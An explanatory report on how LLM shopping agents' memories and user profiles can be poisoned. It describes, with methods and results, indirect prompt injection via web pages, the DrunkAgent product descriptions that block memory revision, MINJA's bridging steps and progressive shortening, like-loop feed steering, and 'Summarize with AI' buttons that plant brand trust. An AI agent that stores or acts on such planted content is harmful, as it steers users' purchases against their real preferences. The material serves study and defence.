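# Memory poisoning and manipulation of user profiles in LLM shopping agents

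## How a shopping agent remembers its user

A shopping agent is a program built around a large language model that helps a person shop by searching for products, comparing them, and recommending or buying one. Many agents have persistent memory, which is information they store in one session and can use in later ones. The user profile is the part of that memory that describes the person, including their sizes, tastes, past purchases and standing instructions. A stored preference is a single entry in the profile that records what the user likes, avoids or always wants. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false or unauthorised content that influences its later behaviour. The profile is the obvious target for sellers because an entry such as "prefers Brand X" may lead the agent to favour Brand X for months, long after the web page or email that carried the claim has disappeared.

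A preference passes through several steps between a conversation and a purchase, and a false preference can fail at any of them.

### From a remark to a recommendation

Take a runner who mentions to her agent in March that she has wide feet, and who asks it in May for running shoes under $120. For the remark to affect the shoes, some piece of software has to decide in March that it is worth keeping (the memory write) and put it in a store. In May, software has to pick it out again (retrieval), and the model has to act on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, a study of an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning, put this into two formulas. The March conversation is

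M' = M ∪ W(U, M)

M is the memory bank, the set of entries that exist before the conversation. U is the user's input, and it has two parts, U = (q, d): q is what the user asks, and d is whatever she links or attaches, such as a web page or a document. W is the memory-writing mechanism. It takes the input and the existing entries and returns new ones, here perhaps only "needs wide-fit shoes". The sign ∪ is set union, so M' is the old bank plus whatever W returned. The May conversation is

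y = G(U', R(U', M'))

U' is the new request. R is the retrieval mechanism, which selects the entries in M' that seem relevant to U'. G is the step in which the language model generates the response y, which can be an answer, a recommendation or, if the agent has the tools to place one, an order.

The d inside U is where an attacker gets in. W works on the whole of U, so text that a stranger wrote on a web page reaches the writing step together with the user's own words, and nothing in the formula keeps them apart. By May the page is no longer there to inspect. G receives only the new request and the retrieved entries. (The notation is tidier than real products are. A union only ever adds, whereas commercial systems also revise and delete entries.)

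Pulipaka and colleagues distinguish two arrangements for W. In one, the model that talks to the user writes its own memory by calling a memory tool. They place ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in this group. In the other, a separate program called a memory manager, often another language model, monitors the conversation and selects what to keep. Their example is Mem0, which developers can attach to their own agents. A model that writes its own memory can recognise a suspicious page and store nothing, though a page designed to mislead it about shoes is also designed to influence what it stores. Mem0 runs asynchronously, after the exchange, so Pulipaka and colleagues point out that a defence cannot intervene during the conversation. In principle, the manager could store a planted sentence even if the assistant ignored it.

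Memory stores also differ in what they hold. Trajectory memory keeps the raw record of past tasks, including the pages the agent saw. Consolidated memory keeps summaries or extracted facts instead. Hostile text enters a raw record without any program having judged it to be a fact about the user, but the agent later retrieves it with its surrounding context, so a careful model might notice that it came from an advertisement. Consolidation can filter out hostile text, but any that gets through becomes a short statement, such as "prefers Brand X running shoes", that doesn't show whether it came from the user or a shop's page.

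Retrieval commonly works by embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each entry, and each new request, into a long list of numbers (a vector), in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors a and b align:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching components, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system scores every entry against the request and passes the k highest to the model, a method called top-k retrieval. In an invented example, the request is "running shoes under $120", and the planted entry "prefers Brand X running shoes" might score 0.81, while the true entries "needs wide-fit shoes" and "has a dog that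 sheds" score 0.74 and 0.12. If k is 2, the model receives both entries about shoes, but if k is 1, it receives only the planted one. Because the score measures similarity in topic and not truth, an attacker can guess the user's likely requests and phrase a false entry to resemble them, as Pulipaka and colleagues did.

### When a false preference changes the choice

This example, with invented numbers, shows how a retrieved entry can affect an agent's ratings. An agent rates two pairs of running shoes from 0 to 10 on price, reviews and match with stored preferences, weighted at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The match rating is the share of stored preferences that the shoe satisfies, times ten. The runner's profile holds two true entries, wide fit and a cushioned sole, and both pairs satisfy both. Someone then adds a third entry to the profile, "prefers Brand X".

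| Shoe and profile | Price | Reviews | Fit with stored preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand Y, true profile | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9.1 |
| Brand X, true profile | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8.2 |
| Brand Y, false entry added | 8 | 9 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Brand X, false entry added | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8.2 |

Brand Y was ahead by 0.9 and is now behind by about 0.4. It lost ground because it now satisfies only two of the three preferences, while the Brand X shoe's score did not improve. In general, if the profile already holds n true preferences that both shoes meet, the false one lowers Brand Y's score by 4/(n + 1) points, so a false entry has less effect in a fuller profile, at least under this rule. With n = 2 the loss is 1.33, which is more than the lead of 0.9, but with n = 5 it is 0.67 and Brand Y still wins.

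The agent also still chooses Brand Y if that brand's lead without the false entry is large enough. If the Brand X pair cost more and were rated 4 on price, its total would be 7.6, and the agent would choose Brand Y even with the false entry in place. The entry also makes no difference if retrieval misses it, if Brand X would have won anyway, or if the user asks for Brand Y by name and the agent obeys. But an agent that treats "prefers Brand X" as a filter and searches only for that brand will pick Brand X however good the alternative is. Real agents rarely compute a visible sum. A language model weighs the considerations in text, so researchers can't tell in advance how many points an entry is worth and have to measure it in experiments.

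*Shopping Companion* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to measuring it for honest mistakes. The researchers, at Alibaba's international commerce division, built a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, 200 of them kept for testing, from about 1.3 million products on the shopping site Lazada. In half the tasks, the agent has to find a single product. In the rest, called "add-on deals", it has to assemble several products that satisfy a voucher and a budget. A language model wrote the user's preferences, which never appear in the request, into a dialogue. The researchers hid this dialogue in a chat history about recipes, weather and birthdays that averages 56 sessions and about 106,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The agent can search this history, open whole sessions, search the catalogue, and open product pages. It succeeds if a language model judges that its final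 recommendation meets both the request and the hidden preferences. Human reviewers largely agreed with the model's judgments.

GPT-5, the strongest model Yu and colleagues tested without extra training, succeeded in 75% of single-product tasks and 54% of add-on deals, an average of 64.5%. When they gave it the sessions that contained the user's preferences, the average rose to 79%, so failures to find and read the preferences correctly had lowered it by about 14 points.

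How the errors spread matters more here than the totals. Across 200 runs, GPT-5 consulted memory mostly in the first few turns, then switched to a long loop of searching and viewing products. Once it had formed a wrong idea of what the user wanted, its later searches followed that idea, and it rarely recovered. Yu and colleagues then had a simulated user intervene between the two phases. A hint that something was wrong or missing raised the average to 68.5%, and naming the faulty preference without giving its correct value raised it to 70%. That closes a little over a third of the gap, even with a user who notices the error and points to it.

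Nobody attacked these agents, and a recommendation is still one step short of a purchase. The commonest failures in the 69 unsuccessful runs also had other causes, chiefly recommending products without checking their attributes or whether they came from the same shop. And the researchers removed or regenerated any preference they had written that contradicted a statement already in the chat history. This makes for a fair test, but a poisoned profile will often contain exactly such a contradiction, with the user's real taste in one entry and the planted one in another. The benchmark gives good reason to think that a wrong preference, once the agent has adopted it, steers the whole search. How often an agent would adopt a planted one is a separate matter. (GPT-5 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model.)

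### How someone can falsify a profile

The most direct way to poison an agent's memory is to get a false entry written to it. Attackers usually do this by indirect prompt injection, placing instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, so that it treats them as commands. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a marketing page that makes an assistant remember that "the user prefers Brand X drinks", although the user never said so.

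An attacker can also forge the experiences from which the agent infers a preference. Suppose the agent's record shows three earlier orders of Brand X shoes and a satisfied comment after each, all of them fake. If the memory manager then stores "prefers Brand X", the entry follows logically from a false record. Checking the entry alone would not reveal the problem, and deleting it might not help for long, because the memory manager could infer it again the next time it processes the record.

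The agent may also record someone else's real preference as the user's. This can happen without an attacker, for example when a flatmate borrows the user's laptop or the user shops for a nephew's present. An attacker who can get one person's words attributed to another doesn't need to invent a preference.

Sellers benefit most clearly from memory poisoning, especially those whose products people buy repeatedly. Affiliates, who earn a commission on sales they refer, benefit if the stored preference is for a particular shop or deal site. A competitor may prefer a negative entry, such as "avoids Brand Y", which is probably harder to notice because the user doesn't see the products the agent leaves out.

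An ordinary injection can serve the same people, but the hostile page has to be in the model's context while the user is shopping, and its influence ends with the session. With a poisoned profile, the user can encounter the page while reading about something else, and the later shopping session contains no hostile page. The attacker also gets repeated chances. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent retrieves a planted preference for 70% of relevant requests and follows it in 60% of those cases. The agent then has a 42% chance of following the preference on each relevant request. If the requests were independent, a single memory write would have about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in five requests.

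### What the assistants on the market store, and whether they can buy

Amazon's assistant is the clearest case of a large shop that keeps such a profile. Amazon replaced its shopping assistant Rufus with Alexa for Shopping on 13 May 2026, Axios reported in *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). Amazon says that the assistant draws on preferences, shopping history and conversations from both its store and its Alexa devices, and that the information flows in both directions. Customers can ask what the assistant knows about them and correct details such as family members, pets, interests and dietary needs. When the assistant was still called Rufus, Amazon's examples of what it remembered were two sons who love sports, a golden retriever that sheds, and a preference for organic produce. According to its help page, *About Alexa for Shopping*, Amazon keeps this context separate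 for each profile a customer logs into. That should help when flatmates have their own profiles, but not when a customer buys something for another person, such as a present for a nephew.

Alexa for Shopping can also make purchases. Auto Buy orders a chosen item when its price falls to a level the customer has set, and a page that Amazon (2026) updated on 16 November still lists the feature. "Buy for Me" completes the whole purchase of eligible products from other online shops, using the customer's main address and credit card. Scheduled Actions can fill the cart every month for the customer to review and check out.

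Memory matters more in some of these than in others. With Auto Buy, the customer has already picked the item, so a false preference could only have mattered earlier, when she was choosing. But Amazon also invites requests like "add my favorite protein bars to my cart", where the assistant has to work out the brand from past orders or from what it remembers. A stored preference can then determine the choice alone, whereas in the running shoes example it was one of three ratings.

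ChatGPT is a general assistant that also shops. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, it considers the user's query and context such as Memory and custom instructions when it selects products. For example, a user who dislikes clowns may not see clown costumes when shopping for their dog. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the possible sources of memory: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Other people write most of the email in a user's inbox, but only a test could show whether a promotional email can leave a brand preference in ChatGPT's memory.

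ChatGPT stores saved memories as separate items, either at the user's explicit request or as useful context. An improved version of the feature keeps a running summary and updates it continually, which makes it consolidated memory in the sense above. Memory can also shape the search query, so a stored preference may narrow the range of products before the user sees any. A "Sources" list under a response can show which chat, file or email contributed to it, though OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. To remove a remembered fact, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat in which the fact first came up, and any other copies, including those in files and connected apps.

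OpenAI found the first version of Instant Checkout, ChatGPT's earlier payment step, too inflexible and let merchants use their own checkouts. On 13 November 2026, it announced a wallet in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The wallet works through "dots", OpenAI's always-on personal agents, which learn from the user's feedback and carry context across channels, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's Dots explained*. A dot can complete each purchase only after the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, and confirms with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). The payment network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one.

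This protects well against an order the user never wanted, but it seems weaker against a false preference. A runner who sees a plausible pair of Brand X shoes at a plausible price, charged to the right card, has no reason to refuse, because the screen shows neither the better pair nor the memory entry that ruled it out.

Few people are exposed to this yet. OpenAI offers the wallet to a limited number of US subscribers on its Pro plan, and DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from AI agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. Meta's agent Muse, which also offers shopping, has more than 10 million users, although Amazon has blocked it from its store. Google began rolling out purchases in its AI search mode and Gemini app in Canada on 4 November, according to the Polish news report *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI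 płacić za zakupy*. The same report says Walmart plans agent profiles in which customers approve every purchase by default but can let an agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. OpenAI also intends to let users approve some kinds of purchase in advance. Within such a limit, the agent could place an order based on a stored preference before the user has seen the product.

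## Early experiments on recommender profiles and shared shopping memory

Shops and video sites kept user profiles long before language models could read them, and outsiders could already falsify those profiles. Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) showed in *Take This Personally* that an attacker could change what users of three popular web services saw without the users or the services knowing. They called this a pollution attack. Later researchers applied the idea to recommenders and agents built on language models, which can be attacked through the text of a product listing, the agent's own likes, or other customers' stored sessions.

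### Forged histories on Amazon, YouTube and Google

The 2013 attack used cross-site request forgery. A web page can make a visitor's browser send requests to other sites, for instance to fetch an image. Sites recognise visitors by small files called cookies. The browser attaches the other site's cookies to the request, so that site treats the request as the visitor's own. Xing and colleagues hid requests in a page that made a visitor's browser silently "view" an Amazon product or "search" for a phrase. The services accepted activity that began on other people's pages, partly because it gave them more data for personalisation, so the attack needed no flaw in the browser.

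The attacker had to choose the false activity carefully. At the time, Amazon's home page showed five lists of recommendations based on browsing. Four started with products the customer had recently viewed and added products that other customers bought with them. The fifth showed the top results for the customer's latest search. To promote a juicer through the first four lists, the attacker looked for a related product that made the juicer appear when viewed. For the fifth, the attacker only needed a search phrase that singled out the juicer. The researchers did not alter purchase histories because forging purchases could have had unintended consequences.

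In January 2013, the researchers tried this attack on the 100 best-selling products in each of Amazon's 32 categories. On average, about 78% of the 3,200 products appeared among the recommendations. The rate was only 5% for gift cards, where Amazon tended to show its own cards instead, and 25% for films and television, where it often recommended a different episode or the whole series. Among 3,000 randomly chosen products, less popular ones were harder to promote. A product in the top 2,000 of its category had at least a 50% chance of promotion through forged views, and one in the top 10,000 had at least a 30% chance through forged searches. The attack worked worst for obscure products because they have few links to others, although their sellers perhaps had the most reason to try it.

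All the Amazon accounts were new, but Xing and colleagues argued that this made no difference on Amazon because it based these lists entirely on the most recent activity, which it kept in the browser's cookies. If so, a few real views would presumably have pushed the false ones out.

On YouTube, older history did matter. With new accounts, the promoted videos appeared beside all 114 test videos for each of the 100 channels the researchers tried. The attack worked for 14 of 22 volunteers with long viewing histories. Ten volunteers let the researchers examine their accounts, and the attack tended to be less effective on those with longer histories, much as true preferences dilute a false one in the running shoes example. The tendency was loose, though, and one account with almost 3,500 earlier viewings still showed the promoted videos almost 80% of the time.

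In the Google tests, a few forged searches just before a real one improved the position of 44% of the websites already on the first page of results, but the effect wore off after ten minutes or four searches. A broader set of forged searches, meant to change the user's long-term profile, helped only 17% of first-page websites, but in a sample of 100 successful cases, 72% of the gains survived 60 further searches on unrelated topics.

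In one of the YouTube experiments, a small group of users also changed data that YouTube applied to other users. The researchers uploaded two videos and asked volunteers to watch one after the other. After fewer than 70 views of each, YouTube treated the videos as related. When the researchers then forged a view of the first on accounts that had watched neither, YouTube recommended the second.

These results concern recommendations and rankings, not how many people bought a promoted product, and they describe the three services as they were in 2013. Xing and colleagues called the attacks fragile because a site can block them by accepting only requests that carry a token it has issued, though it then loses the data it collects through other sites. The general weakness is harder to remove, because the recommendation software worked as designed but relied on records of events that never happened.

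### A product description that blocks learning

*Get the Agents Drunk* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents DrunkAgent, an attack that exploits the fact that sellers write the product descriptions a language model reads. The target was AgentCF, a research system in which a language model plays one agent for every user and another for every product. Each agent has a plain-text memory. A user agent's memory describes the person's tastes. A product agent's memory starts with little more than the title and category, and comes to describe the kind of person who likes the product. As the agents interact, the model revises both memories to fit what users actually chose. To make a recommendation, it reads the user's memory and those of ten candidate products, then ranks the products.

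DrunkAgent poisons the product's memory rather than the user's. The attacker needs only to edit the description of one product, which sellers can normally do, and to read public information such as titles and reviews. The attacker doesn't know the system's model, its prompts or anything in the users' memories. The altered description combines a fluent sales text with instructions meant to stop the model from revising the product's memory. If the instructions work, the sales text stays in the memory however users react to the product.

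To find a good sales text, the attacker practises on a substitute. GPT-4 drafts ten versions. A small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, then gets a ranking task in which a generic user chooses between several popular products and the attacker's, which comes last in the list. Each version m receives the score

s(m) = log P(r | X, m) = Σ log P(rᵢ | X, m, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

X is the ranking task and r is the answer the attacker wants, with his product in first place. The model generates answers one token at a time, so the probability of r is the product of the probabilities of its tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, and its logarithm is the sum of their log probabilities. A higher score means the substitute model is more likely to rank the product first. In each round, the attacker keeps the five best versions, recombines pieces of others and has GPT-4 smooth out the result. The search runs for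 up to 20 rounds on the attacker's side, so the shop never sees the failed versions.

Yang and colleagues tested the result on Amazon review data for CDs, office products and musical instruments. To save costs, they cut each dataset to about 100 users and between 483 and 777 products. They attacked the basic AgentCF and two variants, all running on GPT-3.5-turbo. The AgentRAG variant also retrieves relevant entries from the user's long-term memory, and AgentSEQ adds the user's past choices in order. For comparison, they applied six existing attacks to the same descriptions. One inserts typos, one inserts punctuation, two swap words for similar ones, one adds words of praise, and one has ChatGPT rewrite the text to make it more attractive.

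The table gives the percentage of users for whom the target product came first, or among the first three, out of ten.

| Products and system | First, unaltered | First, best of six older attacks | First, DrunkAgent | Top three, unaltered | Top three, DrunkAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDs, AgentCF | 5.1 | 8.1 | 40.4 | 16.2 | 43.4 |
| CDs, AgentRAG | 5.1 | 6.1 | 31.3 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| CDs, AgentSEQ | 4.0 | 16.2 | 49.5 | 15.2 | 51.5 |
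| Office, AgentCF | 3.1 | 6.1 | 24.5 | 9.2 | 25.5 |
| Office, AgentRAG | 5.1 | 8.2 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 21.4 |
| Office, AgentSEQ | 3.1 | 12.2 | 14.3 | 4.1 | 15.3 |
| Instruments, AgentCF | 4.1 | 3.1 | 22.7 | 11.3 | 23.7 |
| Instruments, AgentRAG | 2.1 | 2.1 | 13.4 | 10.3 | 14.4 |
| Instruments, AgentSEQ | 1.0 | 5.2 | 14.4 | 11.3 | 15.5 |

DrunkAgent beat the older attacks in every test, though only narrowly for office products on AgentSEQ. Its success looks more modest in the last column, because when the promoted product didn't come first, it rarely came second or third. A random order would put any product in the top three for 30% of users, and the promoted product stayed below that in all six tests with office products and instruments. The unaltered products also did worse than chance, possibly because the prompt listed the target last. DrunkAgent therefore made a poorly placed product the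 first choice for a minority of users, which could still be valuable if an agent buys whatever it ranks first.

The most informative test removed parts of the attack. On the basic AgentCF, the optimised sales text without the blocking instructions put the CD first for 7.1% of users, compared with 5.1% for the unaltered description and 40.4% for the full attack. Without those instructions, the target product came first for 6.1% of users in office products and 3.1% in instruments. A product memory that kept learning from users largely corrected the misleading sales text, so the attack had to block that correction. Yang and colleagues report that the instructions blocked it every time.

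A shop might notice such a description. The researchers measured how inconspicuous the text was by its perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the wording, and DrunkAgent scored lower than the older attacks. But the blocking part consists of overt commands to a machine, which a moderator who read the listing would probably notice. As a defense, paraphrasing the descriptions with OpenAI's o1 did not stop the attack, and it made the attack somewhat stronger for office products.

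GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old. A current model might well ignore commands in a product description, and this experiment can't settle whether it would.

### Steering an agent through its own likes

Agents find it harder to refuse an attack that contains no commands. In *The Like Trap*, Xing, He and Li (2026) studied an agent that manages someone's social media account and likes posts on her behalf. The platform records the likes and shows the agent more posts like them. The experiment involved no products, but a shop that learns from an agent's clicks and orders could create a similar loop.

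The platform in the experiment is a simulator called OASIS. It represents the user's profile and every post as vectors and scores a post p for a user u like this, in slightly simplified notation:

score(u, p) = cos(u, p) × (1 + average of cos(p, q) over recently liked posts q)

The first factor measures how well the post matches the user's profile. The second is near 1 when the post has little in common with posts the agent recently liked and approaches 2 when it closely resembles them. Recent likes can therefore almost double the score of a post that matches the profile poorly.

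Xing, He and Li calculated how poorly an attacker's post can match the profile and still compete with ordinary posts. Let σ be the profile similarity of the weakest ordinary post that still makes the platform's shortlist. If ordinary posts scatter evenly around the profile, an attacker's post can match that post's score with a similarity as low as σ/(2 − σ²), or about 0.59 when σ = 0.80. Once the recent likes are all near copies of the attacker's post, it scores 0.59 × 2 = 1.18. The ordinary post has a similarity of only about 0.47 to those likes, so it also scores about 0.80 × 1.47 = 1.18. Before the agent had liked anything, the attacker's post would have lost by 0.59 to 0.80.

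The platform will show the agent such posts only after the agent has liked similar ones, so the attacker builds a chain of posts leading to them. A language model writes five groups of 40 posts. The first group stays close to the user's profile, and each later group moves a little further away while remaining similar to the one before. The attacker publishes all 200 at once, and likes for each group raise the scores of the next. The attacker has to know the user's profile text, but not which model the agent runs on.

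The researchers simulated 50 users for 400 rounds each, with about 2,000 ordinary posts. In every round, the platform drew ten posts at random from the 100 highest-scoring posts, and only the five latest likes counted. Six models served as the agent, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 pro. Posts from the last group took an average of 179 to 247 rounds to first fill half the feed, depending on the model. Between 48 and 68 of the 200 planted posts reached the shortlist but would not have done so on similarity to the profile alone, and the agents liked 32 to 57 of these.

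The planted posts didn't have to be especially persuasive, because the scoring rule amplified whatever GPT-5.4-nano liked. The model liked about 9% to 14% of the planted posts it saw, depending on their style, and 12% of the comparable ordinary ones.

In these runs the agent itself remembered nothing, and the history that mattered belonged to the platform. In a separate test with GPT-5.4-nano, the researchers gave the agent a memory of its last one, two, five or ten likes and varied what they told it about them:

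| Setting | What the agent learned about its memory | Effect on the planted posts |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The list of recent likes, without guidance | The basis for comparison |
| Favour | It tends to like posts similar to those on the list | They took over the feed sooner |
| Diverse | It tends to avoid similar posts and prefers novelty | They came later, and far fewer reached the shortlist through likes |

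The instruction had more effect than the number of likes in memory. This is awkward for shopping agents that personalise, because they will normally work in something like the favour setting. A taste for novelty may be harmless when choosing books or music, but a runner who needs wide shoes needs them every time. The agent had actually liked every post in its record, so a check for forged entries would find none, whereas on Amazon in 2013 the views themselves were false.

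The attack would be more complicated on a real platform. The simulation had one user at a time and ignored the popularity and age of posts, which could make the planted material either less or more prominent. A seller copying the method would also need dozens of product listings tailored to one customer's profile, which is a lot of work for a single sale.

### How one customer's session can mislead another

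Some agents keep one trajectory memory for all users and retrieve examples from it for similar tasks, so an attacker who corrupts it can reach many customers at once. The agent learns more from these examples about how to do a task than about what a particular user likes. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that an ordinary user can corrupt such a memory just by making requests. They named the attack MINJA.

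For a new request q, the agent retrieves the k past requests that resemble it most, each with the reasoning R that followed, and places them before the model:

(q₁, R₁), (q₂, R₂), …, (qₖ, Rₖ), q

The model tends to follow the reasoning in the examples when it handles the query q. Suppose an attacker wants customers who ask for product A to end up with product B. The attacker needs a record in which a normal request for A leads to reasoning about B, but can't write it directly because the agent generates the reasoning, and an honest request for A gives the agent no reason to consider B.

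MINJA closes this gap with what Dong and colleagues call bridging steps, short pieces of reasoning that give a pretext for moving from A to B, such as that something is missing or wrong with A. To make the agent produce this reasoning, the attacker adds extra text to the request, called an "indication prompt", that leads towards the pretext.

A record with this extra text would be of limited use to the attacker because it doesn't resemble a normal customer's request, so the agent might not retrieve it. The attacker therefore repeats the request several times, removing a little more of the extra text each time, a procedure called progressive shortening. The agent retrieves the earlier corrupted records as examples and keeps producing the same reasoning. The final request is an ordinary one for A, without the extra text, but the reasoning stored with it still leads to B.

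RAP, the shopping agent in the experiment, stores a session only if the user is satisfied with it. The attacker is the user during the attack, so he can presumably approve his own sessions.

Dong and colleagues ran RAP in WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products from Amazon. They chose nine pairs of products, each with one that a customer asks for and one that the attacker wants to promote. For each pair, they started with an empty memory and randomly mixed 15 attack requests with 50 ordinary ones. They then tested the agent on 30 new requests for the first product, with three retrieved records as examples each time.

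With GPT-4, the injection rate was 96.3% and the attack success rate was 77.4%, although success rates for individual pairs ranged from 56.7% to 96.7%. With GPT-4o, the two rates were 99.3% and 98.9%. The agent's performance on requests for other products fell by only 1.5 points with GPT-4 and 0.7 with GPT-4o, so a shop that monitored overall quality would have seen little sign of the attack.

The paper's overall averages of 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for attack success combine these shopping tests with four others, two on an agent that looks up hospital records and two on an agent that answers exam questions. Injection exceeded 95% in all six tests, but attack success ranged from 57.0% in one of the hospital tests to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o, so the average attack success is a poor estimate for shopping agents. GPT-4o was easier to mislead than GPT-4 in the shopping tests, but both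 followed the false reasoning on 68.9% of the exam questions, so the results don't show that newer models are generally easier to mislead.

An attack counts as successful here if the agent's response contained the planted reasoning, whether or not the agent completed its task. In the shop, this means the agent turned towards the wrong product, which is one step before buying it.

The contents of the memory may also have favoured the attacker. None of the 50 ordinary requests mentioned the product under attack, so when a test customer asked for it, every stored session about that product came from the attacker. Dong and colleagues varied the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, and the success rate in the shopping test with GPT-4o stayed between 96.7% and 98.9%. But if the added requests were also for other products, they would hardly have competed for the three places. Competition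 seems to have had more effect in one of the hospital tests, where requests look much alike whichever patient they concern. The success rate there fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of ordinary requests rose.

A busy shop would have many sessions from honest users for a popular shoe and perhaps none for an obscure one, so niche products seem more likely targets. Other researchers retested MINJA under more realistic conditions in January 2026. The section on provenance, validation and isolation covers their results.

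Filtering the requests helped only partly. Asked to check for any potential risk, GPT-4o flagged 53 of the 135 shopping attacks and none of 50 ordinary requests. With a narrower instruction written for the hospital agent, it caught almost all the attacks on hospital records but none of those on the shop. OpenAI has since released successors to both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the attack and filter rates may not hold for the models that shops use now.

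### Which shops would share a memory?

MINJA works only if a service keeps different customers' sessions in a shared memory, retrieves them as examples for other customers, and adds new sessions with little scrutiny. Dong and colleagues argue that shared memory is common in agent frameworks because agents need many varied examples to perform well. This is plausible for the research systems they cite, but it may not hold for shops.

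Their commercial example is ChatGPT. They say its "Improve the model for everyone" setting lets all users share their saved memories, but this seems doubtful. The name suggests that OpenAI uses the data to train its models, which is different from retrieving one user's saved memory as an example for another user's request. OpenAI's list of the sources of ChatGPT's memory, described above, includes nothing from other users' accounts, and Alexa for Shopping separates its memory by profile. Based on those descriptions, neither assistant meets the assumption of shared memory.

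Other services might share memory between users. A shop could let its assistant learn from successful sessions across all customers, so that later customers benefit when one finds a good route through a confusing catalogue. A small retailer could add a ready-made agent to its website and never separate the memory by user. A family or office that shares an account also shares its memory, although the attacker would have to be a relative or colleague. The shop would be the most attractive target, because anyone can become its customer.

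Shops have also long pooled data through statistics on which products people view or buy together. The 2013 experiment with two YouTube videos showed that a few dozen people could influence such data when the items were new. A stored session is much more useful to a competitor because it can also give the agent a reason to reject the product the customer asked for, while these statistics can only link one product to another.

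Dong and colleagues point out that MINJA could still work when customers have separate memories, because an attacker could hijack a customer's account and make the requests from there. But the attack is then much less worrying. Each hijacked account exposes only one customer, and someone who controls it can change the saved preferences directly, or perhaps place an order, without bridging steps. For a shop that keeps customers' memories separate, the more serious danger is content that the victim's own agent reads and stores, as in eTAMP, a product-page attack that a later section describes.

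## Companies that plant recommendations through "Summarize with AI" buttons

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to make ordinary readers' AI assistants remember them as trusted sources. They used a web button, usually labelled "Summarize with AI", that opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request tells the assistant to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft's security researchers, who found the practice in real use rather than staging it, called it AI Recommendation Poisoning.

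### From a click to a later recommendation

Most major assistants accept a request as part of a web address. When someone opens the link, the text at the end of the address appears in the assistant's input field. Microsoft gives Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok as examples, and The Decoder describes a real website with buttons for six assistants. Such links also have honest uses. For example, a recipe site can offer one that asks ChatGPT to adapt a dish for twelve guests.

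Suppose the runner from the earlier example reads a training guide on a shoe shop's website in March and clicks the "Summarize with AI" button. The button opens her assistant in her own account, with its memory of her, and gives it a request to summarize the guide and remember the shop as a trusted source on running gear. The assistant writes the summary and may also save the description of the shop. Unless it tells her, she has no reason to check. When she asks in May for shoes under $120, the saved entry can influence where the assistant searches and whose advice it repeats.

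A hostile web page reaches the assistant as attached content (d in the earlier notation), but the button puts the company's words into the request itself (q), where they look as if the runner typed them. This makes it less useful to separate the user's instructions from external content, which is a common defence. Microsoft says Copilot makes this distinction, but that alone can't catch text that arrives as an instruction from the user. Copilot also filters prompts for known attack patterns, which could catch it.

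The last step may be easier than the running shoes example suggested. Tenable, a security company, found that ChatGPT has memory on by default and includes saved memories as fixed context for each response. An entry therefore doesn't have to match the request more closely than other entries to reach the model. ChatGPT's newer running summary may treat saved entries differently.

Sources disagree about how much chance the user has to intervene. Microsoft says the request runs automatically after the click. Casey Markee, a consultant to food bloggers, argues in Search Engine Land's *AI buttons* that readers can see the text, edit it or ignore it. Both may be right about different assistants. Briefly's *Microsoft*, a digest of a report by The Register, says The Register opened a link that told Perplexity to summarise a news article like a pirate and got a summary in pirate-speak.

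Microsoft demonstrated the steps with a button on a fictional website. After the click, the saved memories of "a popular AI assistant", which Microsoft doesn't name, listed the site as a trusted source for future recommendations. The demonstration doesn't include a later question to test whether the assistant would recommend the site. Microsoft also gives a hypothetical example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a planted memory.

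### What Microsoft counted

Over 60 days, the researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts that tried to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services, software, and food and recipe sites. All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. (An AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), gives over 50 companies, apparently by confusing companies with prompts.)

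The sample probably misses many companies, because a button that exists only on a website leaves no trace in email unless someone sends the link. But the count of prompts also says little about reach, since each distinct prompt counts once whether ten people received it or a million. The number of purchases a campaign changes is roughly

purchases = n × c × w × b

Here n is the number of people who see the button, c the share who click, w the share of clicks after which the assistant stores the entry, and b the share of those users who later buy something because of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people see the button, 1% click, 30% of clicks lead to a stored entry, and 2% of those users buy something because of it. The campaign then changes six purchases. If the assistant refuses to store the entry, the campaign changes none. Microsoft's field data don't include any of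 the four numbers. The company publishes a search that some customers can use to identify which of their employees clicked such a link, but its report doesn't give the total number of clicks.

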